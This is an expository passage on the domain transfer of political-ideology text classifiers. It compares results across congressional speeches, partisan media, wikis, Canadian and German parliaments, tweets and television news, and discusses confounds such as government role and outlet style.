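Yan and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on congressional speech could label individual articles. They assembled three collections of texts only from openly partisan sources, because articles in mainstream newspapers are mostly neutral.

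The first collection was the Congressional Record from 2005 to 2014, divided into about 212,000 single-speaker passages. The second had 16,676 politics articles from Salon, a left-leaning website, and 2,904 from Townhall, a right-leaning one. The third came from two volunteer-written online encyclopedias. Conservapedia is a conservative response to Wikipedia, and RationalWiki is a liberal response to Conservapedia. Yan and colleagues took the pages in political categories as they stood in a given year, which gave them up to 3,938 pages from Conservapedia and 1,480 from RationalWiki.

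Political vocabulary changes quickly, so Yan and colleagues also had to control for time. A classifier trained on two years of Salon and Townhall articles had an AUC of about 0.89 on articles from the following year, and it did worse with each further year. In the main experiment, they therefore trained and tested only on texts from the same year and averaged the results across years. This left some very small samples, such as 27 Townhall articles from 2005 and 123 Salon articles from 2014, so the results for individual years must have been noisy.

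The table gives the AUC of their word-counting classifier, logistic regression on pairs of neighbouring words, before any attempt at adaptation.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the two wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The two wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifier did well when trained and tested on the same collection and badly when tested on a different one. A neural network that represents a sentence by merging neighbouring words did slightly better in two of the tests involving the wikis, but its AUC was only 0.59 when it was trained on Congress and tested on the media.

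The classifier trained on congressional speech had an AUC of 0.83 on speeches and 0.67 on media articles. This drop of 0.16 understates the transfer loss, because the media articles were easier to classify than the speeches. A classifier trained on media articles reached 0.92 on them, 0.25 higher than the one trained on speeches. Much of the drop on Twitter came from ordinary users being hard to classify, whereas the drop here comes entirely from the transfer.

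The loss in AUC was almost the same in both directions, although Yan and colleagues stress that transfer worked better from Congress to the media than from the media to Congress. The classifier trained on media articles had an AUC of 0.59 on congressional speeches, compared with 0.83 for one trained on speeches, a loss of 0.24. There is still some asymmetry relative to chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. The classifier trained on Congress kept 40 per cent of the margin above chance that was achievable on media articles, and the one trained on media articles kept 27 per cent of the margin achievable on speeches.

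The classifiers failed completely on the wikis. One possible reason is that RationalWiki's contributors often criticise conservatives and repeat their phrases in doing so. The two wikis also cover many subjects that Congress seldom debates, such as pseudoscience.

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, an earlier version of the study, Yan, Lavoie and Das trained one classifier on each collection and used all three to rank the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators from liberal to conservative, based on the text each had added to pages about US politics. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator ranked most liberal by the Congress classifier came 282nd in the media classifier's ranking and 487th in the wiki classifier's. But Wikipedia requires a neutral style, so the text may have contained little ideology for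 any classifier to find. In that case, the rankings would disagree even if the three classifiers had learned much the same thing.

### Adapting the classifier with denoising autoencoders

A classifier trained on speeches gives no weight to a phrase that occurs only in media articles. Domain adaptation tries to fix this with unlabelled texts from the target domain, which are usually easy to collect. Yan and colleagues used the marginalized stacked denoising autoencoder, which Chen, Xu and colleagues had developed for product reviews (*Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, 2012).

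Chen and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier that is trained on book reviews and then applied to reviews of kitchen appliances. The phrase "energy efficient" did not appear in its training data, so the classifier ignores it. But in unlabelled appliance reviews, "energy efficient" tends to occur with words like "good" and "love", which also occur in book reviews. If the program adds some weight for "good" and "love" to its representation of any review that contains "energy efficient", the classifier can use what it learned from book reviews.

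The method works as follows:

1. Pool the texts from both domains without their labels, and represent each text as a list of numbers x, one for each word or phrase.
2. Corrupt each text by setting every number to zero with probability p, which gives a damaged version x̃.
3. Find the table of weights W that best restores the originals from the damaged versions, by minimising the sum of ‖x − Wx̃‖² over all texts.
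4. Apply W to the undamaged texts and squash the results into the range from −1 to 1. Repeat the procedure on the output to add further layers.
5. Join the original numbers to the output of every layer, and train an ordinary classifier on the labelled texts from the source domain.

The corruption is essential because, without it, the best way to restore a phrase would be to copy it, and the program would learn nothing about other phrases. When a phrase may be missing, the program has to infer it from the phrases around it.

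"Marginalized" means that the program never actually corrupts any text. Let S be the table that records how often each pair of phrases occurs together, and let q = 1 − p be the chance that a phrase survives. The average result over infinitely many random corruptions is then

W = PQ⁻¹

where P has the entries qS throughout, and Q has qS on the diagonal (each phrase with itself) and q²S elsewhere. This leaves out a constant term that the program never corrupts. The formula replaces a long training process with one calculation, which cut the time for the largest test from over two days to minutes.

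As an invented example of what W does, suppose that "death tax" and "nanny state" each occur in 100 texts, that 60 texts contain both, and that a phrase survives half the time. The formula then gives the restored value of "death tax" as 0.90 times its own value plus 0.33 times the value of "nanny state". A column that contains "nanny state" but not "death tax" gets a value of 0.33 for "death tax", before squashing. If the classifier has learned from speeches to associate "death tax" with Republicans, it can now classify the column as right-leaning.

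The method worked well on reviews. Across 380 pairs of product types, the average error fell from 13.9 per cent for a classifier without adaptation to 10.3 per cent with five layers. On political text it achieved very little:

| Trained on → tested on | AUC without adaptation | AUC with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Congress → media | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Congress → wikis | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Media → Congress | 0.59 | 0.60 |
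| Media → wikis | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Wikis → Congress | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Wikis → media | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The average gain was about 0.02, while the transfer losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.39.

This may be because the method learns which phrases occur together. In reviews, phrases of praise often appear with other praise, and complaints with other complaints. In political writing, phrases probably occur together mainly because they concern the same subject. A Democrat and a Republican who argue about inheritance will both mention farms, small businesses and the budget, so the program links these phrases without learning which side prefers them.

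The method also does not force the two domains to look alike. Chen and colleagues found that the domains were easier to tell apart after the transformation. *An Extended Framework for Marginalized Domain Adaptation* (2017) later added a term that favors features the domains share, and adversarial training can be used to learn such features with neural networks. Yan and colleagues did not try either approach. Even if such a method worked perfectly, it would not correct for concept shift.

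### Did the adaptation fail, or do the concepts differ?

Yan and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. The adaptation method might have failed, probably because the classifier learned peculiarities of its training texts instead of a more general left-right distinction that would have fitted them equally well. Or no such distinction might exist, because being a Democrat in Congress and writing for a left-leaning website are different concepts.

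They ran two experiments to decide between them. In the first, they kept only the word pairs that occurred at least five times in both Congress and the media, so that the classifier could not rely on phrases specific to one domain. In the second, they added labelled media articles to the training speeches, from none up to 80 per cent of all the articles, and tested on the rest. They compared the result with a classifier trained on media articles alone. They reasoned that if the two domains share one concept, adding media examples should not make the classifier worse.

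Adding speeches to the training data never helped, and once the classifier had at least 10 per cent of the media labels, it did worse with the speeches than with the articles alone. Keeping only the shared word pairs lowered the scores further. Yan and colleagues concluded that the concepts are distinct and that there is much less hope for a classifier that works in any domain.

The experiment shows that one set of model weights cannot fit both collections well, but not that the collections have little in common. There are about eleven times as many speeches as articles. If Yan and colleagues used both collections in full, about 93 per cent of the training texts would be speeches even with 80 per cent of the articles added. Their program gave the two parties equal weight in training, but did not do the same for speeches and articles.

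Suppose there are only two partisan phrases, equally common and independent of each other. The first indicates a right-leaning text in both domains, while the second indicates a right-leaning text in Congress and a left-leaning one on the websites. A model trained only on articles would learn weights of +1 and −1. A model fitted by least squares to a mixture of 93% congressional speech and 7% articles would give the first phrase +1 and the second 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × (−1) = +0.86. It would therefore give the second phrase the wrong sign in every article, even though one of the two phrases has the same leaning in both domains.

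A fairer test would use EasyAdapt, as Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues did on Twitter, to let a phrase count differently in speeches and articles. Giving each speech less weight than each article would also help. If the speeches still added nothing under either method, the case for distinct concepts would be much stronger.

Another possible explanation is that word counts don't capture whether an author uses a phrase like "death tax" sincerely or mockingly. Mockery is probably more common in online columns than in floor speeches, so the best weights for word pairs would differ between the two domains even if a careful reader would judge whole speeches and articles by the same standard.

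### Learning the outlet instead of the ideology

The media collection has only one outlet on each side, so "left" means Salon and "right" means Townhall. The classifier can therefore use any difference between the two sites, including house style, regular subjects and the habits of individual writers. Yan and colleagues removed text that identified the outlet and checked the classifier's strongest features for other identifying text, but these steps can't remove a site's style. They concluded that "being from Salon or Townhall" differs from being a Democratic or Republican speech. That can be true even if each side uses similar language in Congress and in the media.

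For an additional experiment in the published paper, Yan and colleagues collected articles from two more outlets on the left, *New York Magazine* and the *Guardian*, and two on the right, Breitbart and Fox News. They trained the same kind of classifier on one left-right pair and tested it on another.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Magazine* and Breitbart | Salon and Townhall | 0.706 |
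| Salon and Townhall | *New York Magazine* and Breitbart | 0.700 |
| *New York Magazine* and Breitbart | *Guardian* and Fox News | 0.725 |
| *Guardian* and Fox News | *New York Magazine* and Breitbart | 0.702 |

Within a single pair, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.93. Changing outlets therefore lowered the AUC by about 0.2, even though the training and test texts were both political news articles from the same years.

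On Salon and Townhall, a classifier trained on other news outlets scored 0.706, and the one trained on Congress scored 0.67, or 0.69 with adaptation. The two tests cover different years, but the scores are close enough that speeches seem to be nearly as good as other outlets' articles for training. Most of the 0.25 transfer loss would then come from losing the ability to recognise Salon and Townhall, which a classifier can learn only from those outlets' own articles. The difference between congressional and journalistic language would account for a small part.

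The outlets on each side also differ politically, so some of the loss between pairs may come from concept shift. An experiment with one outlet per side cannot separate concept shift from other causes. Later classifiers trained on a mixture of many datasets transferred better, which would be surprising if left and right meant something different in every kind of text.

### Transfer by subject

Performance from Congress to the media also varies widely by topic, which the overall AUC does not show. Yan and colleagues sorted the speeches and articles into 40 topics, using a program that groups texts by shared phrases, and trained a separate classifier for each topic. They ranked the topics by cross-validation performance within the training domain, then tested each classifier on texts about the same topic in the other domain. Only the working-paper version gives the exact results.

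| Topics included | Congress → media | Media → Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5 | 0.817 | 0.636 |
| Best 10 | 0.783 | 0.611 |
| All 40 | 0.736 | 0.558 |
| Worst 10 | 0.653 | 0.513 |
| Worst 5 | 0.638 | 0.524 |

Classifiers trained on congressional speech did best on topics such as the economy and Social Security, health insurance, climate change and the war in Iraq. They did worst on procedural language, political philosophy and discussion of individual people, among other topics. This is probably because the parties had clear positions on taxes and health insurance, which columnists could adopt along with the vocabulary. When Congress has no settled partisan language on a subject, a classifier can't learn any from its speeches to apply to columns.

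Yan and colleagues also name abortion as a subject that transfers badly, but their topics don't separate it cleanly. "Planned Parenthood" is a typical phrase in one of the five worst topics and in one of the five best, which mixes abortion with stem cells and evolution. Some listed phrases, such as "support homeopathy" and "de Gaulle", seem to come from the wikis, so they may have run the topic program on more than speeches and news articles.

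The AUC of 0.817 is close to the 0.83 that the ordinary classifier reached within Congress, but this comparison understates the loss. The classifiers for the five best topics scored between 0.92 and 0.96 within Congress, so they lost at least 0.1 in the transfer. Even so, an AUC above 0.8 is hard to reconcile with the view that partisan language in Congress and in the media has little in common.

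Splitting the texts by topic may also help in itself, since the average over all 40 topics was higher than the 0.69 for a single classifier with adaptation. The ranking requires no labels from the target domain, so a researcher can choose in advance the subjects on which a classifier is likely to transfer. Texts on all other subjects, however, remain unclassified.

### Do the media copy Congress?

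Yan and colleagues suggest that speeches help to classify media articles because the media pick up phrases from politicians. To test this, they looked for three-word phrases that were new in a given year and appeared in both collections. They then compared when each phrase first appeared in each collection, leaving out days when Congress was in recess. Congress used the phrases first, by a median of six days and a mean of eight.

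The lead is not reliable for any single phrase. The working paper gives a standard deviation of about 23 days, so if the gaps follow a bell curve, the media used roughly a third of the phrases first. The congressional collection is also larger, so a phrase that politicians and journalists start using on the same day will usually turn up there first. In their earlier version, Yan and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the Congressional Record, and the median lead shrank to an average of two days. Both leads could also be explained by party strategists or advocacy groups coining a phrase that politicians and columnists then adopt.

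### The same legislators in speeches and press releases

Classifiers lose much less accuracy on a new kind of text when it comes from the same people as the training text. Yan and colleagues collected the 2013 and 2014 speeches of 401 members of the House of Representatives, and up to 100 recent press releases each from 202 of them. They combined each member's speeches into one text, did the same with the press releases, and trained classifiers to predict the member's party.

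| Trained on | Tested on speeches | Tested on press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 0.938 | 0.988 |
| Press releases | 0.935 | 0.978 |

The transfer loss is close to zero. The classifier trained on speeches even did better on press releases than the one trained on press releases, perhaps because its training data covered twice as many members of Congress.

There are two reasons not to expect this from other pairs of domains. First, combining a member's texts removes most of the random error, as it did for Twitter users. Second, the two collections share members. When Yan and colleagues tested within one kind of text, they left the member being tested out of the training set. For the transfer tests, they describe training on one collection and testing on all the members in the other, so the classifier had apparently seen other texts by the same people. It could have recognised a member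 from the name of a town or a local project, a source shortcut that works in both collections.

The result also holds only for party, not for differences within a party. Yan and colleagues estimated members' DW-NOMINATE scores from speeches and from press releases, and neither set of estimates identified a party's moderates. Within a party, the two sets were almost unrelated, even though they described the same people. Estimates from Barberá's method, applied to Twitter follows, did match members' votes within each party.

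Yan and colleagues infer that legislators send different messages to different audiences. The differences within a party may instead mostly reflect subject matter, such as a member's committee work, with little ideology in either kind of text. Under either explanation, a classifier that can still tell left from right in a new kind of text may not measure how far left or right an author is.

### A phrase model on television news

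Researchers still use phrases from Congress to measure media slant. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested a recent version of the method on American television. They split transcripts of about 408,000 news programmes from six stations between 2013 and 2025 into segments of about 800 words.

Dutta and colleagues trained their phrase model on congressional speeches from 2015 and 2016. They selected the 1,000 most partisan word pairs that occurred at least 20 times in the television transcripts, then fitted a regression that predicts a legislator's DW-NOMINATE score from how often the legislator uses each pair. For legislators left out of training, the predicted scores correlated with the actual scores at r = 0.849.

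Dutta and colleagues tested the model on 250 television segments that three trained research assistants rated on an eleven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.225, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation. Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to score each segment from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), without training it on any labelled segments. They repeated the comparison on segments that people had labelled for a 2022 study of television bias.

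| Method | Correlation with the ratings of 250 segments | Correlation with the labels from the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase model trained on Congress | 0.225 | 0.119 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.796 |

GPT-4o agreed with the research assistants about as well as the assistants agreed with each other. It did equally well on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so it was not simply reproducing what others had written about a programme. Four other language models showed similar agreement.

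The correlation of 0.92 is probably higher than it would be on typical television news. Dutta and colleagues chose the 250 segments to cover the full range of GPT-4o's scores, and correlations tend to rise when a sample contains more extreme cases. The 0.796 on labels from another study is a better guide, although those labels had only three categories. The phrase model did far worse on both sets.

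Domain shift is only one reason the phrase model's correlation fell from 0.849 to 0.225. The first figure is for legislators, each with a large body of speeches, and the second is for five-minute television segments. Dutta and colleagues trained only on legislators who had used the selected word pairs at least ten times, whereas many segments may contain just one or two. The two tests also measure different things, since a legislator's score comes from votes and a segment's rating comes from someone's impression of the text. Gentzkow and Shapiro found a correlation of 0.40 with reader ratings for newspapers that used the phrases at least 25,000 times, which suggests that more text would help but not solve the problem.

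The segments are long enough to score accurately, however. Dutta and colleagues trained a smaller neural network on about 43,000 television segments that GPT-4o had scored, and its scores correlated at 0.923 with the research assistants' ratings. Word counts can also work when they come from television itself. A method that compares the wording of cable news with that of the broadcast networks reached a correlation of 0.819 on the 224 cable segments in the sample. It measures how much a segment differs from broadcast news but not in which direction, so the direction presumably came from the station, which would raise the correlation. Even so, the phrase model seems to have failed mostly because it learned its phrases from congressional speech.

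## Evidence from Canada and Germany: changes of government, tweets and newspapers

A classifier trained on parliamentary speeches learns whatever distinguishes one party's speeches from another's, which includes both ideology and whether the party is governing or criticising the government. While the same party stays in power, the classifier cannot separate language that reflects a party's beliefs from language that reflects its role. A change of government makes it possible to distinguish them, because the parties swap roles but keep most of their beliefs.

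### Liberals and Conservatives trade places in Canada

In *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?* (2010), Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues used a change of government in the Canadian House of Commons. The Liberals governed during the 1997–2000 parliament, and the Conservatives governed during the 2006–2008 parliament, with the Liberals in opposition. The researchers combined everything a member had said in one parliament into a single text, then trained a support vector machine on TF-IDF-weighted word counts to distinguish liberals from conservatives. They tested question period, when opposition members question ministers, separately from debates on legislation.

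| Trained on → tested on | Question period | Debates | Always choosing the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 → 1997–2000 | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 2006–2008 → 2006–2008 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
| 1997–2000 → 2006–2008 | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 2006–2008 → 1997–2000 | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

These results are for the English transcripts. Within one parliament they look excellent. *Computational Identification of Ideology in Text* (Riabinin, 2009) had earlier reported up to 98 per cent on the first parliament and presented this as a success in classifying members by ideology. Across the change of government, the classifiers did worse than a program that always chose the larger side, even though some members sat in both parliaments and so appeared in both the training and test data.

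Hirst and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a classifier that had learned to recognise the government and the opposition should call Liberals conservative once they lose power. But a clean reversal would have produced much lower scores, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent in question period. The classifiers may simply have given nearly everyone the label that was more common in training. Labelling every member "liberal", the larger side in the first parliament, would score 44.2 per cent on the second, and labelling everyone "conservative" would score 34.5 per cent on the first. All four results are within two points of these figures. AUC would have distinguished the two explanations, since a reversal would push it well below 0.5.

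### How attack and defence can pass for ideology

The words the classifiers relied on are better evidence that they had learned the parties' roles. In the question periods of 1997–2000, the strongest signs of a Liberal included "hon", "member" and "opposite", because ministers answer "the hon. member opposite". The strongest signs of a conservative were "prime", as in "Prime Minister", and "why". After the change of government, "member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois" became signs of a Conservative, and "prime" a sign of a Liberal.

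Removing the 500 most common words revealed some ideological vocabulary, such as "housing" for the Liberals and "taxpayer" for the conservatives. But the Liberals also stood out for "congratulate" and "progress", and the conservatives for "resign" and "mismanage".

Cross-validation within one parliament cannot detect this problem. Suppose opposition members say "mismanage" three times as often as government members, whichever party is in power, and the two parties are the same size. Conservatives then account for 75 per cent of the word's uses under a Liberal government, but only 25 per cent under a Conservative one. The word indicates opposition equally well in both cases, but its relation to the party label has reversed, which is a case of concept shift.

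Two further experiments by Hirst and colleagues support this explanation. The first added the left-wing parties to the opposition, so that in 1997–2000 it included parties to the left and right of the Liberals. Accuracy in that parliament's question periods barely changed, at 95.6 per cent. In 2006–2008 it fell by ten points, so ideology or party-specific language must have helped the classifier there. The second experiment gave the classifier a single number per member, the share of words expressing positive emotion minus the share expressing negative emotion. Its accuracy in question periods was 81.0 per cent for 1997–2000 and 72.2 per cent for 2006–2008. In both parliaments, positive words indicated the governing party, which was the Liberals in the first and the Conservatives in the second.

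The parties' roles in government and opposition explain only part of the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers combined both parliaments, so that each side appeared in both roles, accuracy in question period was 81.7 per cent for members who had sat in only one of the parliaments, compared with 51.9 per cent from always choosing the larger side. The classifier must have used words associated with a party in either role, or words tied to the issues of one parliament, such as "kyoto" for the Liberals in 2006–2008. For members who had sat in both parliaments, it was barely more accurate than always choosing the larger side.

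Many ordinary social media users attack the government, although they are neither ministers nor opposition members. A classifier trained on data from a period of Liberal government could mistake a left-wing critic of that government for a conservative.

### Role, party and speaker in other parliaments

Labelling members by their votes would not solve the problem in Canada. According to *Legislative Voting in the Canadian Parliament*, the main division in votes is also between government and opposition.

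The European Parliament has no government and opposition in the usual sense. In *Finding positions in parliamentary text*, Hirst (2013) reports that a similar classifier distinguished left from right there with 60 to 77 per cent accuracy, depending on text length. Some of its strongest words were ideological, such as "wages" and "privatisation" on the left and "competitiveness" on the right. Others were source shortcuts from party names, such as "socialists" and "christian".

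In *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments to predict whether a speaker's party was left or right and whether it was in government. The classifiers used short character sequences, with party names masked. Macro F1 was higher for government status than for left or right in 15 of the 24 parliaments with results for both tasks. In Hungary, it was 0.85 for government status and 0.56 for left or right.

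This comparison is rough because the training sets for government status were often larger and some parliaments had few left-wing speeches. The confound can also run in the opposite direction. In Poland, one party governed throughout the period, so a classifier could identify the government by recognising that party. Austria, Slovenia and Ukraine were the only countries where Çöltekin and colleagues could fully arrange the data so that test speakers appeared in training in the opposite role. The scores for government status there were 0.65, 0.54 and 0.45, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. The language of government is therefore not always easy to recognise when the speaker and party don't reveal it.

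In the United States, the president's party does not necessarily control Congress and party discipline is weaker, so Hirst and colleagues speculate that debates there may contain more ideology. Classifiers still lose accuracy when applied to a different chamber or period. In *Classifying Party Affiliation from Political Speech*, Yu, Kaufmann and Diermeier (2008) trained classifiers to predict the party of members of the 2005 Congress. According to Hirst and colleagues, accuracy was 80.1 per cent in the House and 86.0 per cent in the Senate. A classifier trained on the House also worked on Senate speeches from the same year, but one trained on the Senate did not work on the House. This may be because the Senate has only 100 members, compared with 435 in the House, so a classifier can more easily learn the habits of individual senators instead of their party's language.

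Yu and colleagues also found that the House classifier did worse on older Senate speeches than on recent ones. They suggest that the issues or the ideological make-up of Congress had changed. Sapiro-Gheiler (2018) found that party classifiers also did worse on sessions of Congress four or more years away from their training data.

Personal background is another possible confound. In *Predicting Political Ideology from Congressional Speeches*, Argamon and Dunn found that many features that predict ideology also predict a speaker's race, sex, religion and region. They could not tell whether the classifier was mistaking background for ideology or the reverse.

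### The Social Democrats enter government in Germany

In 2013, Germany's Social Democrats (SPD) left the opposition and joined the conservative CDU/CSU in government. Biessmann (2016), in *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, measured how positive each party's words were in speeches in the Bundestag, the German parliament, before and after the change. The SPD's average was negative in opposition and positive in government. Across parties, positive language correlated with being in government at 0.84 before the change and 0.98 after it, although these figures are based on only five and four parties, respectively.

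Biessmann also trained logistic regression on the speeches to recognise each party, then applied it to the parties' election manifestos, each divided by topic into up to eight texts. The classifier trained on speeches after 2013 assigned all eight Green texts to the CDU/CSU or the SPD, the two governing parties. Biessmann attributes this to the governing parties having adopted Green policies. But the words most typical of the Greens in parliament included "fragen" and "anfragen", which refer to questions and formal inquiries to the government. Parties have little reason to use such words in a manifesto, so the classifier may have failed to recognise the Greens when they were not speaking as an opposition. This can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier recognised seven of the eight texts by the Left party, which was also in opposition.

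### A German classifier trained on applause

*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* describes a newer classifier, which a team at the Bundeswehr University Munich tested on both tweets and newspapers. The team trained it partly on records of Bundestag debates from October 2017 to September 2024, in which stenographers note applause and heckling and which party they came from. The team labelled each speech with the parties that reacted favourably, so one text could have several labels, and discarded speeches without any recorded reaction. This left 32,246 labelled texts. The team also used 1,751 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting guide for which parties state whether they agree with specific policy proposals.

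To add variety, the team used the language model Llama 3.1 to rewrite each text five times, in the style of a child, a teenager, an adult, an eloquent person and a tweet. The final dataset had about 570,000 examples. Some were imitation tweets, so the real tweets used in a later test were not an entirely new kind of text for the classifier.

The team fine-tuned 13 transformers, with between 210 million and 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to predict which of six parties would support a text. F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 on the 20% of the data held out for testing, and a German version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored highest. If the team split the data after rewriting it, versions of the same statement could be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate these scores.

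A further step turns the six probabilities into one position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Each party i has an angle θᵢ on a semicircle. The team fixed the Left at −90°, the liberal FDP at 0° and the far-right AfD at 90°, and placed the others according to how often they gave the same answers in the voting guide. This put the Greens at −65°, the SPD at −54° and the CDU/CSU at 38°. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that party i supports the text, the score is

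s = atan2(Σ pᵢ sin θᵢ, Σ pᵢ cos θᵢ) / 90°

where atan2 gives the angle, in degrees, of the combined arrow. For a sentence calling for good daycare and flexible working, one model gave the FDP 0.45, the Greens 0.28 and the SPD 0.27, with little for the others. The score was −0.33, moderately left.

If the Left and the AfD support a text equally, their arrows cancel and the formula gives a score close to zero, even if no moderate party supports the text. In the 2025 voting guide, both parties opposed further military support for Ukraine, so the formula could score a text opposing such support as centrist.

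Whether a party is in government or opposition can also affect the labels, since governing parties presumably applaud each other's speakers and opposition parties attack the same ministers. The team found that the AfD's reactions and positions were less opposed to those of the Left than to those of the Greens or the SPD, and suggested that being in opposition together might be one reason. The training period includes the 2021 change of government, so the training data cover the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the FDP in both roles, but the Left and the AfD only in opposition and the SPD only in government.

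### Accuracy and the length of tweets

The team tested the three models with the highest F1 on 535,200 political tweets by 597 members of the Bundestag, with an equal number of tweets from each party. Accuracy was between 50 and 65 per cent on short tweets and above 80 per cent on tweets of 50 words or more. If the classifier had to name one of six parties, random guessing would score 17 per cent, so even short tweets contained useful evidence of party.

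Each tweet is labelled only with its author's party. According to the voting guide, the Left, the Greens and the SPD all support a wealth tax, so a tweet in favour of one doesn't show which of the three its author belongs to. A classifier that correctly classifies the tweet as left-wing can still get the party wrong, so the accuracy figures may understate how well it distinguishes left from right. However, the figures may overstate how well it would work on ordinary users, who are usually harder to classify, because the tweets come only from politicians, many of whose speeches were probably in the training data.

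In the German tweets, accuracy correlated with tweet length at 0.96 to 0.97, depending on the model. A correlation that high is plausible only if accuracy was averaged over tweets of similar length, because the classifier gets any single tweet either right or wrong. Suppose five equally large groups contain tweets of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 words, and accuracy rises evenly from 55 to 85 per cent. The correlation is 1 across the five group averages but only 0.23 across individual tweets. The German figure therefore shows that average accuracy rises steadily with length, but not that length determines whether the classifier gets a given tweet right.

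Accuracy was higher on longer tweets, but the extra words may not be the cause. Longer tweets may be more political, even after the team's filter, or come from different people. Twitter's ordinary limit is 280 characters, about 40 words of German. Only paying users can exceed it, and only since 2023, so the 100-word tweets, on which accuracy was highest, must come almost entirely from them.

A difference in who writes short and long tweets could by itself produce a large gap in accuracy. Suppose that a classifier labels one party's tweets correctly 90 per cent of the time and other parties' tweets 55 per cent of the time, whatever their length. If the first party writes 10 per cent of the short tweets and 80 per cent of the long ones, accuracy is 58.5 per cent on short tweets and 83 per cent on long ones. A simple check would be to cut long tweets to 20 words and measure how much accuracy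 falls.

Biessmann did roughly the reverse with manifestos. His classifier for the 2009–2013 parliament had an F1 of 0.62 on speeches but only 0.30 on single manifesto statements, half of which had 12 words or fewer. When he joined each party's statements on a topic into one text, F1 rose to 0.86. The authors and sentences were the same, so the improvement must come from the longer texts. For the following parliament, F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.55, still below the 0.65 on speeches. The pooled results rest on only 36 and 32 texts, but they are better evidence than the tweets that length itself matters. The second result also suggests that more text does not always make up for a change of domain.

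### Thirty-three news outlets

For the newspaper test, the Munich team collected about 10 million articles from 33 German outlets, including newspapers, broadcasters and political websites. Articles about sport or entertainment would have pulled an outlet's average towards the centre, so the team trained a separate model to recognise political articles, using the newspapers' own section labels, and kept only articles that the model scored at 0.8 or higher. The team then averaged the ideology scores of each outlet's remaining articles and compared the averages with a survey in which 1,148 people had rated outlets from left to right.

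The best model, Google's Gemma-2-2b, differed from the survey ratings by an average of 0.185 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team describes this as about 9 per cent of the scale, which makes the model seem more accurate than it is because most outlets are near the middle. Judging by the survey ratings in the paper, placing every outlet exactly in the centre would give an average error of about 0.30.

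| Model | F1 on parliament and voting-guide texts | Average error on news outlets |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.82 | 0.186 |
| EuroBERT-610m | 0.79 | 0.419 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| GBERT-large | 0.73 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 0.69 | 0.371 |
| Placing every outlet in the centre | – | 0.30 |

The ranking of the models changed outside the training domain, so a high score on parliamentary text did not guarantee a good result elsewhere. EuroBERT-610m had the third-highest F1 of the 13 models but the largest error on newspapers, well above that of the program that always chooses the centre. Gemma-2-2b rose from fourth place to first, but its lead over DeBERTa-large and GBERT-large is too small to mean much.

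The paper's abstract gives a lower error for Gemma-2-2b, 0.172, but the team obtained it by adjusting the parties' positions on the semicircle to fit the survey ratings of the same 33 outlets. The 0.185 figure is therefore the fairer estimate for outlets the model has not seen.

Even that figure is for averages over thousands of articles, and a single label can be very wrong. In one of the team's examples, Gemma-2-9b gave the anarchist slogan "Property is theft" a score of 0.78, far to the right, perhaps because nobody in the Bundestag debates such ideas. The models also tend to attribute a quoted opinion to the person quoting it.

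## News classifiers tested on outlets they have not seen

A news-trained classifier's accuracy can fall sharply even on other news articles if they come from an outlet missing from its training data. It may therefore be no safer a choice for social media than a classifier trained on parliamentary speeches, even though news articles are written for the public. Yan and colleagues found this drop in accuracy using one outlet from each political side, and Baly and colleagues measured it using 73 outlets.

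### How recognising the outlet earns a high score

Article Bias Prediction, the dataset that Baly and colleagues collected from AllSides, contains 34,737 articles on 109 topics. About 35 per cent are labelled left, 28 per cent centre and 37 per cent right. Only 1,080 articles (3.11 per cent) have a label that differs from their outlet's, so a program that identified every article's outlet and looked up the outlet's rating would be about 97 per cent accurate without assessing the article's politics.

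Ordinary training does not stop a classifier from learning to recognise outlets instead of ideology. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, and an outlet's stock phrases or its way of referring to politicians may be easier to learn than its ideology.

Baly and colleagues removed authors' and outlets' names from the articles, then tested whether BERT could still identify the outlet. It picked the right one out of 73 for 80.1 per cent of articles, compared with 10.2 per cent from always choosing the most common outlet. A classifier that identified outlets this often, gave those articles their outlet's label and chose a label at random for the rest would label about 84 per cent of articles correctly (0.80 × 97 + 0.20 × 33).

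Deleting more words would probably not have helped much. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from the news agency Reuters. Removing Reuters's name, the subject labels and duplicate articles lowered a word-counting classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 highest-weighted words still left it at 0.926. Reuters's style was spread over so many small cues that deleting a short list of words could not remove it.

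### One test set, two training sets

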